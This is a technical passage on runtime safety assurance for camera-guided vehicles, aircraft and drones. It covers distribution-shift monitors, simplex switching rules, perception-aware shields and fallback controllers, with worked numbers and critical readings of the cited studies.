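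The times in the same table also apply to harmless changes, which cause false alarms. A runway with slightly paler concrete might raise the average score by 0.2 standard deviations without affecting the position estimate, and the monitor would then give a false alarm every few hours. A light shower that raised the score by one standard deviation would trigger an alarm in less than two seconds on average. The figure of 1,000 hours applies only while conditions match the calibration data, so the false-alarm rate in service may depend mostly on how often the scene changes.

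One remedy is to treat the worst harmless condition as normal. *Quickest Change Detection* describes tests that do this by using the normal and failure distributions that are hardest to tell apart. Suppose harmless rain raises the score by one standard deviation and harmful rain raises it by two. The monitor then has to detect a difference of one standard deviation instead of two, which increases its delay for independent frames from 0.45 s to 1.8 s.

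### Martingale tests

CUSUM needs the distribution of normal scores. Conformal test martingales do without it by comparing each score with the earlier ones. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, set out the method, which Vladimir Vovk and others developed:

1. Rank the new score among all the scores so far, and convert the rank to a number between 0 and 1. If the scores are exchangeable, these numbers are independent and spread evenly over that range.
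2. Imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and stakes all of it each time on the new number being high. The odds are fair, so while nothing changes, each bet returns on average exactly what the gambler stakes.
3. Raise an alarm when the gambler's money reaches $C$.

In a fair game, the chance that a gambler's money ever reaches $C$ times the starting amount is at most $1/C$. A threshold of 100 therefore limits the chance of a false alarm to 1% over the monitor's whole life, whatever the distribution of the scores. CUSUM, by contrast, always raises a false alarm eventually. The gambler's money is called a martingale, and it can also be restarted, as in CUSUM, to bound the mean time between false alarms instead.

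The basic test lacks Page's reset, so the gambler loses nearly everything during a long normal period and has to win it back after the change. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas give an example in which the delay is almost certain to be at least about 9% of the time before the change, if that time is long and there has been no false alarm. After ten hours of normal operation, that would be 54 minutes. Even the older CUSUM-style versions can have a delay that grows with $\sqrt\gamma$ instead of $\ln\gamma$. For $\gamma = 72$ million, the square root is about 8,500 and the logarithm is about 18.

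Their method starts a new game at every frame and combines the results. It learns from the data which scores and bets work best, and for large $\gamma$ it needs only about $\ln\gamma/I$ frames to detect a change, the same as if both distributions were known. In a simulation with a shift of 1.2 standard deviations, restarting alone made detection up to about 350 times faster than the basic test. They also prove that the chance of a false alarm within the first $m$ frames is at most $m/\gamma$. For example, if $\gamma$ is 1,000 hours, the chance of a false alarm in the first ten hours is at most 1%. A long mean time between false alarms doesn't guarantee this by itself, because a monitor could often raise a false alarm early and still have a long average if it sometimes ran for years without one.

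These results are new, and the experiments use simulated numbers, not camera images. The theory also assumes independent observations, so it doesn't apply to successive frames of a video. Sinha and colleagues rejected sequential conformal methods for the same reason when they designed their monitor for a single taxi run.

### Predicting which image is newer

*Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (Luo, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) avoids correlated frames by using only one random image from each taxi run. A small neural network receives this image and an older one, in random order, and predicts which is newer. If conditions haven't changed, the network can be right only half the time, however good it is, so accuracy well above 50% indicates a change.

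After $n$ runs with $S_n$ correct predictions, the martingale is

$$M_n = \frac{e^{S_n}}{\left(\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{2}e\right)^n}.$$

Each correct prediction multiplies the running score by 1.46, and each wrong one multiplies it by 0.54. The alarm goes off when the score reaches 100, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%. After each prediction, the network also trains on the new image, which takes less than two seconds on a laptop.

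They tested the method in X-Plane 11 with a taxiing aircraft whose perception network had trained only on clear mornings. In one experiment, the older images came from mornings and afternoons, and the new ones followed in order through the evening. They compared it with the conformal martingale that Vovk and colleagues recommend in *Retrain or not retrain* (2021), applied either to the raw images or to features from a trained network. Over 100 trials, the results were:

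| Method | Runs before the alarm (average) | Trials without an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Recency prediction | 14.5 | 0 |
| Conformal martingale on images | 161.2 | 34 |
| Conformal martingale on features | 37.4 | 1 |

Recency prediction was almost as fast as its formula allows. Even a perfect network needs 13 correct predictions in a row for the martingale to reach 100. A network with 80% accuracy would need about 26 runs, and below 62% accuracy the martingale tends to shrink. When the camera was slightly out of position, the method took 21.8 runs on average to raise an alarm. In 300 trials without a change, it raised two false alarms, a rate of 0.7%.

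In a hardware test, a robot imitated a spacecraft that docks by camera. After each docking, the researchers stuck another white strip over the visual target. The alarm came at the 21st attempt, and the robot first failed at the 30th. Neither of the other methods raised an alarm before the failure. This was a single sequence of dockings, so the nine-attempt lead could easily have been different.

Luo and colleagues say that the method isn't meant to trigger a safety response during a run. It needs at least 13 runs, and the taxiing aircraft has less than four seconds. It also detects any change that the network can recognise, whether or not perception gets worse. Its early alarm in the evening test came when the images still looked much like those from the afternoon. An alarm like that would often be false if used to trigger a fallback, but it could give a maintenance crew good reason to clean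 a lens or collect new training images before the error limit is broken.

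## Deciding when to switch control and when to switch back

An aircraft can need its fallback before any monitor raises an alarm. If the camera controller steers it close to the runway edge, the system must switch to the fallback while braking can still keep the aircraft on the runway. The simplex architecture has a rule for when to switch, but the rule depends on the aircraft's true state.

### The simplex rule

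As before, let $F$ be the set of states from which the fallback, if it starts at once, keeps the machine safe. If $f(x,u)$ is the state one control period after command $u$, the switch accepts the main controller's command only if

$$f(x,u) \in F.$$

Otherwise the fallback takes over immediately, while the machine is still in $F$. The machine never leaves $F$, because every command either passes the test or comes from the fallback, which by definition keeps the machine in $F$.

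Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) show in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* that a popular switching method is unsafe. The method simulates the main controller for a short time and switches only if the aircraft would leave the runway. Suppose it looks 1 s ahead, and the aircraft is 5 m from the centreline, moving at 5 m/s and pointing 7 degrees outwards. After 1 s the aircraft will be 5.6 m out and still on the runway, so the method does not switch. But braking at 1 m/s² from the present position would carry the aircraft to 6.5 m, which is off the runway, so it is already too late to switch. Looking 2.5 s ahead would be enough here if the heading stayed constant, but for any fixed lookahead, some systems need a longer one.

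Reachability analysis applies the rule by computing a set that contains every state the machine could reach in the next period and checking that the whole set lies in $F$. This can be slow. In tests by Miller and colleagues, it took 5 to 11 ms per decision for one car following another, but 876 ms for four vehicles following a leader in formation.

A control barrier function is quicker to evaluate. It is a number $h(x)$ that is negative everywhere outside $F$. For the taxiing aircraft, it can be the margin that would remain after braking:

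$$h = 6 - y - \frac{v^2\sin\theta}{2a}.$$

The switching threshold then has to be at least as large as the most $h$ can fall in one control period, as *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes. At 5 m/s and 7 degrees, sideways drift lowers $h$ by 0.61 m each second. If the controller can turn the aircraft by up to 5 degrees a second (an assumed value), the growing heading error lowers $h$ by another 1.1 m each second. In a 0.1 s control period, $h$ can therefore fall by 0.17 m, so the fallback has to take over when $h$ drops below 0.17 m. *A Timing-Based Framework for Designing Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems under Safety Constraint* (2022) uses the same kind of threshold for a car following another.

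A designer can also do the slow calculation in advance and store $F$. Backward reachability starts from the unsafe states and finds every state from which the fallback can't avoid them. $F$ contains all the other states. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar map with a forward calculation, for a delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its path. The method divides the possible position and heading errors into cells and keeps those from which the fallback provably returns to a stable core region without exceeding the 1 m limit. The safe cells depend on how sharply the path bends, so the method stores one map for each range of curvature. At run time, the switch accepts only states that are safe in every map that applies to the path ahead. Each decision took 0.028 ms on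 average and 4.13 ms at worst.

One period of lookahead is enough if the robot moves exactly as the model predicts. Real robots deviate from the model, so Jäger and colleagues used a more realistic simulation to find how much lookahead their switch needed.

### Learned switching rules

The simplex rule can be more cautious than necessary. A machine may be in a state that the fallback can't handle but from which the main controller would have returned safely. Miller and colleagues therefore train a neural network by reinforcement learning to choose the controller at each step. The network earns a point whenever it uses the main controller and pays a penalty for an unsafe state. They prove that an optimal policy never gives up safety for points if a safe policy exists and the penalty is

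$$\frac{r_{\max}}{\gamma^n(1-\gamma)},$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, and $n$ is the number of states (in practice they use the number of steps in a run). With their settings for car following, $\gamma = 0.995$ and 150 steps, the penalty is about 424 points.

They compared the network with a reachability rule in 100 randomised runs of each scenario. The table gives the share of time the main controller was in charge:

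| Scenario | Learned rule | Reachability rule |
|---|---|---|
| Car following another | 65.3% | 19.5% |
| Vehicle following a turning leader | 56.6% | 7.4% |
| The same, with an obstacle | 52.5% | 77.9% |
| Aircraft following a leader among obstacles | 89.0% | 48.1% |
| Four vehicles in formation | 46.8% | 53.8% |

Neither rule led to an unsafe state in these runs, but no failures in 100 runs is compatible with a failure rate of up to 3%. The proof covers an optimal policy, which training may not find. The reachability rule is also a weak comparison. Except in car following, $F$ was too hard to compute, so the rule used the unsafe shortcut of checking only whether the main controller was about to reach an unsafe state.

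A more basic objection is that the learned rule relies on the main controller to bring the machine back when it is outside $F$, and a camera-guided controller may not do that if its camera has failed. The rule also uses a neural network where ASTM F3269, an industry standard for run-time assurance in aircraft, calls for a verified component.

### When the state estimate is in doubt

Suppose the camera reports that the aircraft is 2 m from the centreline and parallel to it, when it is really 5 m away and pointing 7 degrees outwards. The rule fails because the switch uses the reported state to calculate a margin of 4 m, when the true margin is −0.5 m.

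The repair is to test every state the aircraft could be in. If $X_t$ is the set of possible states, the switch accepts a command only if

$$f(x,u) \in F \quad \text{for every } x \in X_t.$$

For the taxiing aircraft, the limits on position and heading error already kept the estimated distance below about 3.2 m. Allowing another 0.17 m for the control period lowers this maximum to about 3.0 m.

If the camera's error exceeds its limit, $X_t$ may not contain the true state, and the repaired rule can fail too. The switch must therefore also respond to an alarm from the perception monitor, even if every state in $X_t$ looks safe.

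### Conformal shielding

Scarbro and colleagues built this kind of test for a taxiing task. In a simulator, a small wheeled robot stood in for the aircraft. It had 15 possible states, combining five positions and three headings, and at each step it could go left, right or straight.

1. For each state and action, they calculate the probability of leaving the safe range within five steps if the aircraft takes that action now and the best possible actions afterwards, with perfect perception. The action is acceptable in that state if this probability is at most $\lambda$.
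2. They calibrate the perception network on about 825 images so that it returns a set of states instead of one. The set contains the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95%.
3. At run time, the shield permits only the actions that are acceptable in every state in the set.

Sometimes no action qualifies, for example when the set includes states near both edges of the taxiway. Scarbro and colleagues call the aircraft "stuck" in this case and leave the response to the designer, who should have a taxiing aircraft brake.

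They used a model checker to calculate how runs of up to 30 steps would end, and compared the results with those of a shield that used only the network's single best estimate. The conformal shield generally made failures less likely, and with 95% sets it also made a successful run more likely. With 99% and 99.5% sets, failures were even rarer, but the aircraft got stuck so often that it completed fewer runs than with the simpler shield.

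The safety guarantee is weaker than these results suggest. Scarbro and colleagues prove that, with perfect perception and no stuck states, the probability of failure within $n$ steps is at most $1-(1-\lambda)^n$. For their strictest setting, $\lambda = 0.1$, this bound is 96% after 30 steps. They give no such bound for imperfect perception. The 95% coverage also may not hold in use, because the shield changes where the aircraft goes, so the images it captures no longer follow the distribution of the calibration images.

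*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) addresses that last problem. For each true state, Scarbro and Mangal estimate how often the network gives each output, with a confidence interval. These frequencies don't depend on how often the aircraft visits the state. The shield combines these estimates with the history of actions and outputs to calculate a range for the probability that the aircraft is in each state.

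For example, suppose the aircraft has a 40% to 60% probability of being left of the centreline, and is otherwise right of it. The network outputs "left", which it does 70% to 90% of the time when the aircraft is on the left and 20% to 40% of the time when it is on the right. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the aircraft is on the left is then between 54% and 87%. If a right turn is safe only from the left, the shield gives the turn the worst-case score of 54% and permits it only if the designer's threshold is 54% or lower.

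They simulated 200 taxi runs of 20 steps with each shield. At the threshold that gave each shield its fewest failures, the results were:

| What the shield uses | Failed | Stuck | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest output only | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% |
| History, with exact frequencies | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| History, with intervals | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |

Allowing for uncertainty in the frequencies seems to prevent some failures, but 200 runs are too few to show clearly how much it helps. A failure rate of one in four is still far too high for a real aircraft. The formal guarantee is also weak, because a 95% threshold at every step guarantees only a 36% chance of staying safe for 20 steps.

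Scarbro and Mangal also tried an older shield that requires safety in every state with nonzero probability. It blocked almost every taxi run from the start, because the network occasionally confuses very different states. So in practice the designer has to rule out some unlikely states and accept the risk that one of them is the true state.

### Repeated proposals

When the switch rejects a command, many modern planners simply propose another. This can defeat a switch that tests each proposal separately. Wan and colleagues consider a statistical test that wrongly accepts an unsafe command 5% of the time. If every proposal is unsafe and the test's errors are independent, the probability that at least one gets through after $k$ tries is

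$$1-(1-0.05)^k,$$

which is 40% after ten tries and 92% after 50. The planner doesn't need to be malicious, only persistent. If the errors are not independent, the probability after ten tries can be anywhere from 5%, when the test makes the same mistake every time, to 50%, when the mistakes never coincide.

Alternatively, the switch can certify a set of commands before it checks any proposal. It works out which commands are safe in every possible state, and executes a proposal only if it belongs to that set. An unsafe command can then be executed only if the set contains one. If the chance of that is 5%, the chance of executing an unsafe command at that step is at most 5%, however many commands the planner proposes.

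Wan and colleagues' separation theorem states that, for the worst possible planner, even one that knows the true state, the probability of executing an unsafe command equals the probability that the certified set contains one. This is because an unsafe command can run only if it is in the set, and a planner that knew the true state could always choose it. A guarantee that holds for every planner therefore requires certifying the set as a whole. The paper is a draft, but this part of the proof is short and easy to check.

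Over a whole run, if the switch computes the set without any random sampling, they show that

$$\Pr(\text{safety violation}) \le \Gamma + \eta,$$

where $\Gamma$ is the probability that the set of possible states ever misses the true state, and $\eta$ is the probability that the fallback or another part of the design-time safety case fails. The planner doesn't appear in the bound, so engineers can retrain or replace it without redoing the safety case. The planner must have no way around the switch, though. A rule that skipped the check whenever the planner reported high confidence would void the guarantee.

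Certifying the whole set is stricter. If each of ten possible commands has its own test, keeping the total error below 5% may require an error rate of 0.5% per test. The theorem also doesn't provide a way to make $\Gamma$ small. The conformal shield certifies a set of actions, so repeated proposals for the same image don't weaken its guarantee, but each new image adds another chance that the predicted states miss the true one.

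### Combining alarms and slowing down

Most machines will have several perception monitors, and the switch has to combine their alarms. Suppose three monitors each miss 10% of violations and each raise a false alarm in 1% of runs without one. If their errors are independent, the combined rates are:

| Switch when | Missed violations | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Any monitor raises an alarm (OR) | 0.1% | 3.0% |
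| At least two do (voting) | 2.8% | 0.03% |
| All three do | 27.1% | 0.0001% |

The monitors are unlikely to be independent in practice. Even if they aren't, OR misses no more than 10% of violations, because it catches every violation that any one monitor catches. A conformal bound on one monitor's miss rate therefore still holds after the designer adds other monitors by OR. Voting can miss up to 15%, and it can overrule the one monitor that is right, as with the deer that only the radar detected. OR is usually better for monitors that detect different things, such as unfamiliar images and disagreement with GPS, while voting makes more sense for several copies of the same measurement.

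A graded response, like the slow and halt commands in the Collins system, makes false alarms less disruptive. The switch can slow the aircraft when one monitor raises an alarm, and stop it if a second monitor also raises one or the first alarm persists. In the earlier example, an aircraft 2 m off centre at 5 m/s had 4.1 s to start braking. If it slows to 3 m/s at the first alarm, it uses up about 1 m of its margin, but the switch can delay the decision to stop until 8.8 s after that alarm. The calculation assumes that the heading stays at 7 degrees, so the switch should hold the steering straight until then. An Air Force Research Laboratory programme extended simplex in a similar way in 2014, with several transition controllers and recovery actions.

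Another graded response is to blend the two controllers' commands. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) does this to avoid sudden changes of control, using weights found by reinforcement learning. Jäger and colleagues warn that the two commands can cancel out. If the fallback steers left to avoid the edge and the camera controller steers right because of a wrong estimate, the averaged command may be to go straight. Blending is a poor response to a perception failure because it keeps using output that may be wrong.

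### Returning control

The simplest policy after a switch is to latch the fallback, so that it stays in control until a person resets it. For the taxiing aircraft, this would block the runway after every false alarm, so designers may want the system to switch control back automatically.

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) gives the usual condition, which is that the main controller takes over again once the system is safe and stable. Jäger and colleagues make this precise with an energy-like function $V(x)$ that falls as the robot settles onto its path. The stable core region contains the states with $V(x) \le c$, and the main controller returns when

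$$V(x) \le \alpha c, \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1.$$

The factor $\alpha$ provides hysteresis, which makes the condition stricter for returning than for staying. If the taxiing aircraft switched to the fallback when $h$ fell below 0.17 m and returned as soon as $h$ rose above 0.17 m, a few centimetres of noise could change the controller several times a second. Requiring a margin of 1 m before returning would prevent this. A minimum time in each mode has a similar effect, but this minimum must never delay a switch to the fallback.

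These conditions cover only the machine's state, not whether perception has recovered. An aircraft that has stopped in the rain may be safe and stable while its camera is still wrong by 7 m. The switch needs separate evidence that perception has recovered before it returns steering to the camera.

It first needs a position from another source, such as a GPS fix or a person, because memory alone isn't enough. If the last good estimate was 2 m and parallel, the aircraft could have stopped anywhere between −0.8 and 4.8 m, and a new camera reading could be wrong by almost 7 m and still be consistent with that range.

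Before the switch returns control, the monitor's score also has to fall well below the alarm threshold. Repeating this test creates the same problem as repeating proposals. If the test wrongly passes 5% of the time and runs every minute, the switch could have a 40% chance of returning control to a failed camera within ten minutes. A designer can avoid this by calibrating on whole stops. Suppose the recordings contain 99 stops during which perception stayed outside its error limit for ten minutes. The designer finds the lowest score in each stop and sets the return threshold at the lowest of the 99. In a new stop of the same kind, the score then has at most a 1% chance of falling below the threshold at any time in the ten minutes.

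A stationary camera keeps producing nearly the same image, so even a long run of good scores at a standstill is weak evidence of how it will perform on the next stretch of runway. The aircraft should therefore start moving again slowly. At 1 m/s, with 4 m of margin and a heading error of 7 degrees, it has about 32 s to start braking if the camera is still wrong. If a second alarm follows soon after the return, the fallback should latch, because the return test has probably failed to detect the problem.

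## Designing a fallback that works without the failed perception

Even a verified fallback controller doesn't help if it uses the same faulty estimate as the controller it replaces. If the camera-based position estimate is off by 7 m, a fallback that uses it to steer the taxiing aircraft back to the centreline will steer it off the runway, just as the normal controller does.

A designer can keep the fallback from relying on the failed perception by giving it only measurements that the failure doesn't affect, by giving it a second, simpler perception path, or by letting it act on the last trusted estimate while allowing for growing uncertainty. Many designs combine these methods.

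### States that are safe without the camera

Sinha and colleagues give the exact definition of a recovery set. Let $g(x)$ be the measurements that stay accurate after perception fails, such as the aircraft's speed. A set $X_R$ of safe states is a recovery set if some recovery policy $\pi_R$, which uses only those measurements, keeps the machine inside it whatever the disturbance:

$$f(x,\, \pi_R(g(x)),\, w) \in X_R \quad \text{for every } x \in X_R \text{ and } w \in W.$$

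This condition doesn't include the camera's estimate, so it holds however wrong the camera is. Once the taxiing aircraft has stopped on the runway, it meets the condition by staying stopped. For a drone, the recovery set can be every state in which it has landed in a safe place with its motors off.

Hovering often doesn't qualify as a recovery set. A drone that can measure its orientation and velocity but not its position can't correct the drift that builds up in wind, so it may eventually leave any region it is supposed to stay in. If a GPS receiver still works, hovering could qualify, at least until the battery runs low.

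### Keeping an escape route open

A recovery set is no help if the machine can't reach it. Fallback-Safe MPC, the method of Sinha and colleagues, therefore plans the way there before anything fails. (MPC is model predictive control, in which the controller repeatedly plans a few seconds ahead and carries out only the first command.) At each step it looks for the best normal plan for which there is also a fallback plan that meets three conditions:

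- While the fallback plan runs, every state the machine could be in is safe.
- At the end of the plan, every state the machine could be in is in the recovery set.
- Both plans start with the same command, so the fallback plan is still usable if the alarm comes one step later.

The set of possible states starts at the size of the error limit and changes with each step as disturbances act on the machine. The fallback plan can limit the set's growth by including corrections based on the sensors that still work. For example, a drone that has lost its position estimate can still keep itself level.

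A fallback plan also has to exist at the next step. Suppose the aircraft has a fallback plan of 50 commands that ends at a standstill, and it carries out the first command without an alarm. The other 49 commands, followed by one more step of standing still, are a valid fallback plan from where the aircraft is now. So if the controller finds a pair of plans at the start, it can always find another pair later. The aircraft also stays safe after an alarm, provided the alarm comes no later than the first violation.

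If the dynamics are linear, standard software solves the planning problem exactly. If they are nonlinear, Sinha and colleagues suggest checking only a random sample of errors and disturbances, which makes the guarantee approximate.

Two simulated drone flights illustrate the method. The drone gets its orientation and velocity from internal sensors and its position from a simulated camera, whose estimates normally lie within a box 10 cm wide around the true position. After a failure, the camera gives random positions up to 10 m from the origin, and a perfect monitor raises the alarm at once.

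In the first flight, the drone is landing when the camera fails. It can't land safely without knowing its height, so its recovery policy is to climb, and the recovery set consists of states high enough for this to work. The drone aborts the landing and flies away. With a planner designed as if perception never fails, the drone crashes. This comparison is a rather weak test, since the second planner has no fallback.

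The second flight is a fairer test. The drone has to cross a road 2 m wide while staying inside a box-shaped region of air. If its camera fails, it can't avoid the sides of the box, so it has to land somewhere off the road. The competing planner also has a fallback, which searches for a safe landing from the last good estimate when the camera fails. By then the drone can't reach either side of the road, and it crash-lands on the road.

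Fallback-Safe MPC uses the same information but flies differently before the failure. It keeps a landing place on the near side of the road within reach, slows as it approaches, and crosses only after finding a plan that reaches the far side. Keeping a safe fallback therefore makes normal flight slower. Each case is a single illustrated flight, so neither shows how often the method would succeed with an imperfect monitor.

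### A second, simpler view of the road

A car on a busy road may have no safe state if it cannot perceive its surroundings at all. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examines four fatal crashes of vehicles under automated control for which US investigators had published reports. In three, the system failed to detect a truck, a trailer or a crash barrier in its path. In the fourth, it disregarded a pedestrian because its classification of her kept changing.

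One solution is a second obstacle detector that is simple enough to analyse. To avoid a collision, a car needs to know how far away an obstacle is and which stretch of road it blocks, but not what the obstacle is. The detector needs a strict limit on how much it can overestimate the distance, whereas underestimating it only causes unnecessary braking.

Bansal and colleagues chose an existing lidar algorithm called Depth Clustering. A lidar has a vertical stack of lasers, and the algorithm compares neighbouring points in each vertical column. On flat ground, the line from one point to the next is nearly level. If the slope of this line changes by more than 10 degrees, the algorithm marks an obstacle. Because the algorithm uses only geometry, they could calculate, for each distance, the minimum height at which an obstacle is certain to be detectable.

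The car normally drives on its neural detector. If the lidar algorithm finds an obstacle that the neural detector missed, the safety layer works out where that obstacle could move in the time the car needs to stop. If the two could collide, it applies the brakes. The guarantee depends on speed, because the car has to be able to stop within the distance at which detection is certain. With a stopping distance of $D$, braking deceleration $a$ and worst-case computing delay $L$, the highest safe speed is

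$$v = \sqrt{(aL)^2 + 2aD} - aL.$$

For an obstacle 0.75 m high, a braking deceleration of 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.01 s, the calculated speed is 17.71 m/s, or 64 km/h, which implies that $D$ is about 21 m. The simulated lidar has a range of 100 m, but its beams spread out with distance, so it is certain to detect the back of a saloon car only within about a fifth of that range.

The delay of 0.01 s looks too short. In the paper's measurements, the worst-case times of the two safety components add up to 0.048 s, which lowers the speed limit to 17.4 m/s. If the car may also have to wait 0.1 s for the next lidar scan, the limit is 16.7 m/s. Poor grip has a larger effect, with a limit of about 13 m/s if a wet road reduces braking to 4 m/s².

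Weather also affects the lidar itself. Bansal and colleagues give a rule of thumb that haze reduces its range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. With 10 m of range, the safe speed would be about 12 m/s, and with 1 m it would be 3.6 m/s. Fog and rain can also cause false reflections, which the analysis excludes.

### How well the lidar path worked

Bansal and colleagues tested the algorithm on recordings from Waymo's driverless cars. They picked 16 clear-weather scenes at random, which contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk and were not too close for the roof lidar, counting the same obstacle again in successive frames. An automatic check accepted 7,402 of the detections. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that the algorithm had missed none of them. In 153 cases they attributed the mismatch to labels that were larger than the obstacle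 or offset from it, and in ten the algorithm had split one vehicle into two. Their reasons are plausible, but the finding of no misses depends on their own judgement of those 163 cases, and the test did not cover rain.

They also ran 2,400 simulations with Baidu's Apollo software, in which a car approached a stationary vehicle from distances of 10 to 100 m. Below 17.71 m/s, the results with a hidden obstacle were identical to those with full braking from the start. Some of these runs still ended in a collision because the car started too close to stop. Above that speed, the lidar path led to more collisions than immediate braking.

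This test probably overstates slightly how well the fallback works. The researchers deleted the obstacle only from the copy of the neural detections sent to the safety layer, so the main software could still detect the vehicle ahead and slow down. They list this as one reason some cars stopped safely even above the limit.

The guarantee covers stationary obstacles and those moving away, and the only response is to brake. It also covers only the step that separates obstacles from the ground. Later steps group the points and filter out noise, and nobody has proved that these steps never delete a real obstacle.

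For the taxiing aircraft, such a path could reveal a vehicle on the runway, but it couldn't replace the camera's position estimate, because the algorithm detects changes in height and the centreline is flat paint.

### Landing an air taxi

*Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (Bansal, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to an air taxi with a lidar underneath. If the lidar finds an obstacle in the landing path that the neural detector missed, the air taxi stops and hovers. This works only if the vehicle can still measure its own position and velocity, which the paper assumes.

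The safe descent speed again depends on how hard the vehicle can brake, which varies with its load, the wind and the health of its motors. A fixed worst-case value makes every landing slow. The air taxi instead estimates its current braking ability as

$$a_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max} + \sigma}{m} - 9.81\ \text{m/s}^2,$$

where $F_{\max}$ is the greatest thrust, $m$ the mass and $\sigma$ the estimated vertical force from wind and other disturbances. It uses the lowest value from a recent period. If the measured braking ability is three times the worst case, the air taxi can descend about 1.7 times as fast.

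If a sudden gust reduces the air taxi's braking ability during the faster descent, the taxi is already moving too fast for the new limit, and it can't slow down instantly. Until it has slowed, it could crash into an obstacle just beyond the detection range. The fixed worst-case value avoids this, as long as it really is the worst case.

### The rule-based path in the Dependability Cage

Aslam and colleagues plan several levels of response for the Connected Dependability Cage, the road vehicle with a rule-based lidar path. Several neural networks normally perceive the scene together, and one monitor compares their results inside a zone around the car that grows with speed. If one network's results differ from the majority's, the car ignores that network. The other monitor checks for unfamiliar objects. If it triggers the switch to the rule-based path, the car can continue under restrictions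 or stop.

The researchers tested both monitors in a car park with a Volkswagen ID.3. In one test, they stuck a picture of a car onto a box. The camera network labelled it a truck, the lidar network didn't recognise any vehicle, and the car made an emergency stop. With only two networks, a majority vote couldn't have determined which one to ignore. In the other test, a person lay on the ground in front of the car. The monitor flagged the person as unfamiliar and the car stopped. After the researchers retrained the network on the recording, it recognised the person and the monitor no longer raised the alarm, so avoiding the person then depended on the neural path alone.

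These tests did not include the automatic switch to the rule-based path, which Aslam and colleagues say they haven't validated yet. The path also classifies objects by shape, and a person lying on the road may fit neither the rectangle for vehicles nor the cylinder for pedestrians. It would be safer to treat any unexplained group of lidar points as an obstacle, as Perception Simplex does.

### Stopping blind

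If no second path exists, the machine has to act on its last trusted estimate. Suppose a car is moving at speed $v$ when its camera fails. It takes a time $\tau$ to apply the brakes and then stops in a straight line with deceleration $a$. If the last position estimate could be wrong by $e_y$ and the last heading estimate by $e_\theta$, the car can end up as far from its intended path as

$$Y = e_y + \left(v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a}\right)\sin e_\theta.$$

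The table shows the sideways drift, excluding the position error, for a car at 20 m/s (72 km/h). It assumes that applying the brakes takes 0.3 s. The braking rate of 7.5 m/s² comes from Perception Simplex, and the other two are assumptions for a wet road and gentle braking.

| Braking (m/s²) | Stopping distance (m) | Drift at 1° (m) | Drift at 2° (m) | Drift at 7° (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 33 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 4.0 |
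| 4 | 56 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 6.8 |
| 2 | 106 | 1.8 | 3.7 | 12.9 |

A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 0.85 m to spare on each side. If its position error is 0.2 m, it can drift another 0.65 m before it leaves the lane. If it brakes hard on a dry road, it stays in its lane as long as its heading error is below about 1.1 degrees. Gentle braking is less likely to surprise the driver behind, but it requires the heading to be right to within 0.35 degrees.

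The taxiing aircraft's error limits of 1.3 m and 7 degrees would be far too loose for a car in a lane. They would also be too loose for the aircraft at this speed, because it would need 206 m to stop when braking at 1 m/s² and could drift 25 m sideways.

A bend adds to the error. If the car brakes in a straight line for 33 m on a curve with a radius of 500 m, it ends up 1.1 m off its path and outside the lane. The fallback therefore has to follow the last known curve, using the wheel speeds and a gyroscope. This is quite accurate over three seconds, since a gyroscope that drifts by 0.1 degrees a second adds only 0.3 degrees of heading error.

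A slow alarm makes the fallback less accurate. If the monitor can take two seconds to detect a violation, the latest estimates may already be bad when the alarm comes. The car has to go back to an estimate at least two seconds old and add the movement it has measured since. At 20 m/s, the car travels 40 m in those two seconds, and a heading error of one degree adds 0.7 m of sideways drift over that distance. With that extra drift, the car can no longer stay in its lane even by braking hard.

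Other road users also move while the car is blind. A pedestrian walking at 2 m/s can cover 6 m in the three seconds the car takes to stop, so a blind stop is certain to avoid pedestrians only if the last trusted image showed nobody within about 6 m of the area the car might pass through. A designer can enforce this in advance by making the car slow down near pedestrians, as the drone did before the road.

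### When stopping is dangerous

A minimal risk condition is the state that a driverless vehicle should reach after a failure. SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary for driving automation, describes it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. It is close to a recovery set, but it is defined by reduced risk, whereas a recovery set has to be safe under a stated definition. If that definition covers only leaving the road, a car stopped in the fast lane is in a recovery set but may not be in a minimal risk condition.

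Suppose a car has stopped in a motorway lane just beyond a bend, and a driver approaching at 30 m/s first sees it from 100 m away. If the driver takes 1.5 s to react and brakes at 6 m/s², they need 120 m to stop, so they hit the stopped car at about 56 km/h. On a street where traffic moves at 10 m/s, the same driver would stop after 23 m. So stopping in the lane may be an acceptable fallback in a town but a poor one on a motorway.

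Pulling over takes the car out of traffic, but the car has to keep moving to do it, so the fallback needs a way to confirm that the path is clear. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 6 m. According to the recall report Cruise filed the next month, the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact and responded by pulling out of traffic.

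Pulling over is a sensible response to many minor crashes, but here the fallback relied on a wrong perception result, the same flaw as in the classical scheme. The car could not rule out that someone was under it, and if someone was, the only safe response was to stay still. Cruise's recall changed the software so that the car would remain stationary after a crash of this kind. The drawback is that a stationary car may block a live lane.

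Reports in 2026 described fatal crashes of Teslas that had stopped on freeways. The accounts of the causes are redacted, so these crashes can't be attributed to a fallback or counted as evidence against fallbacks.

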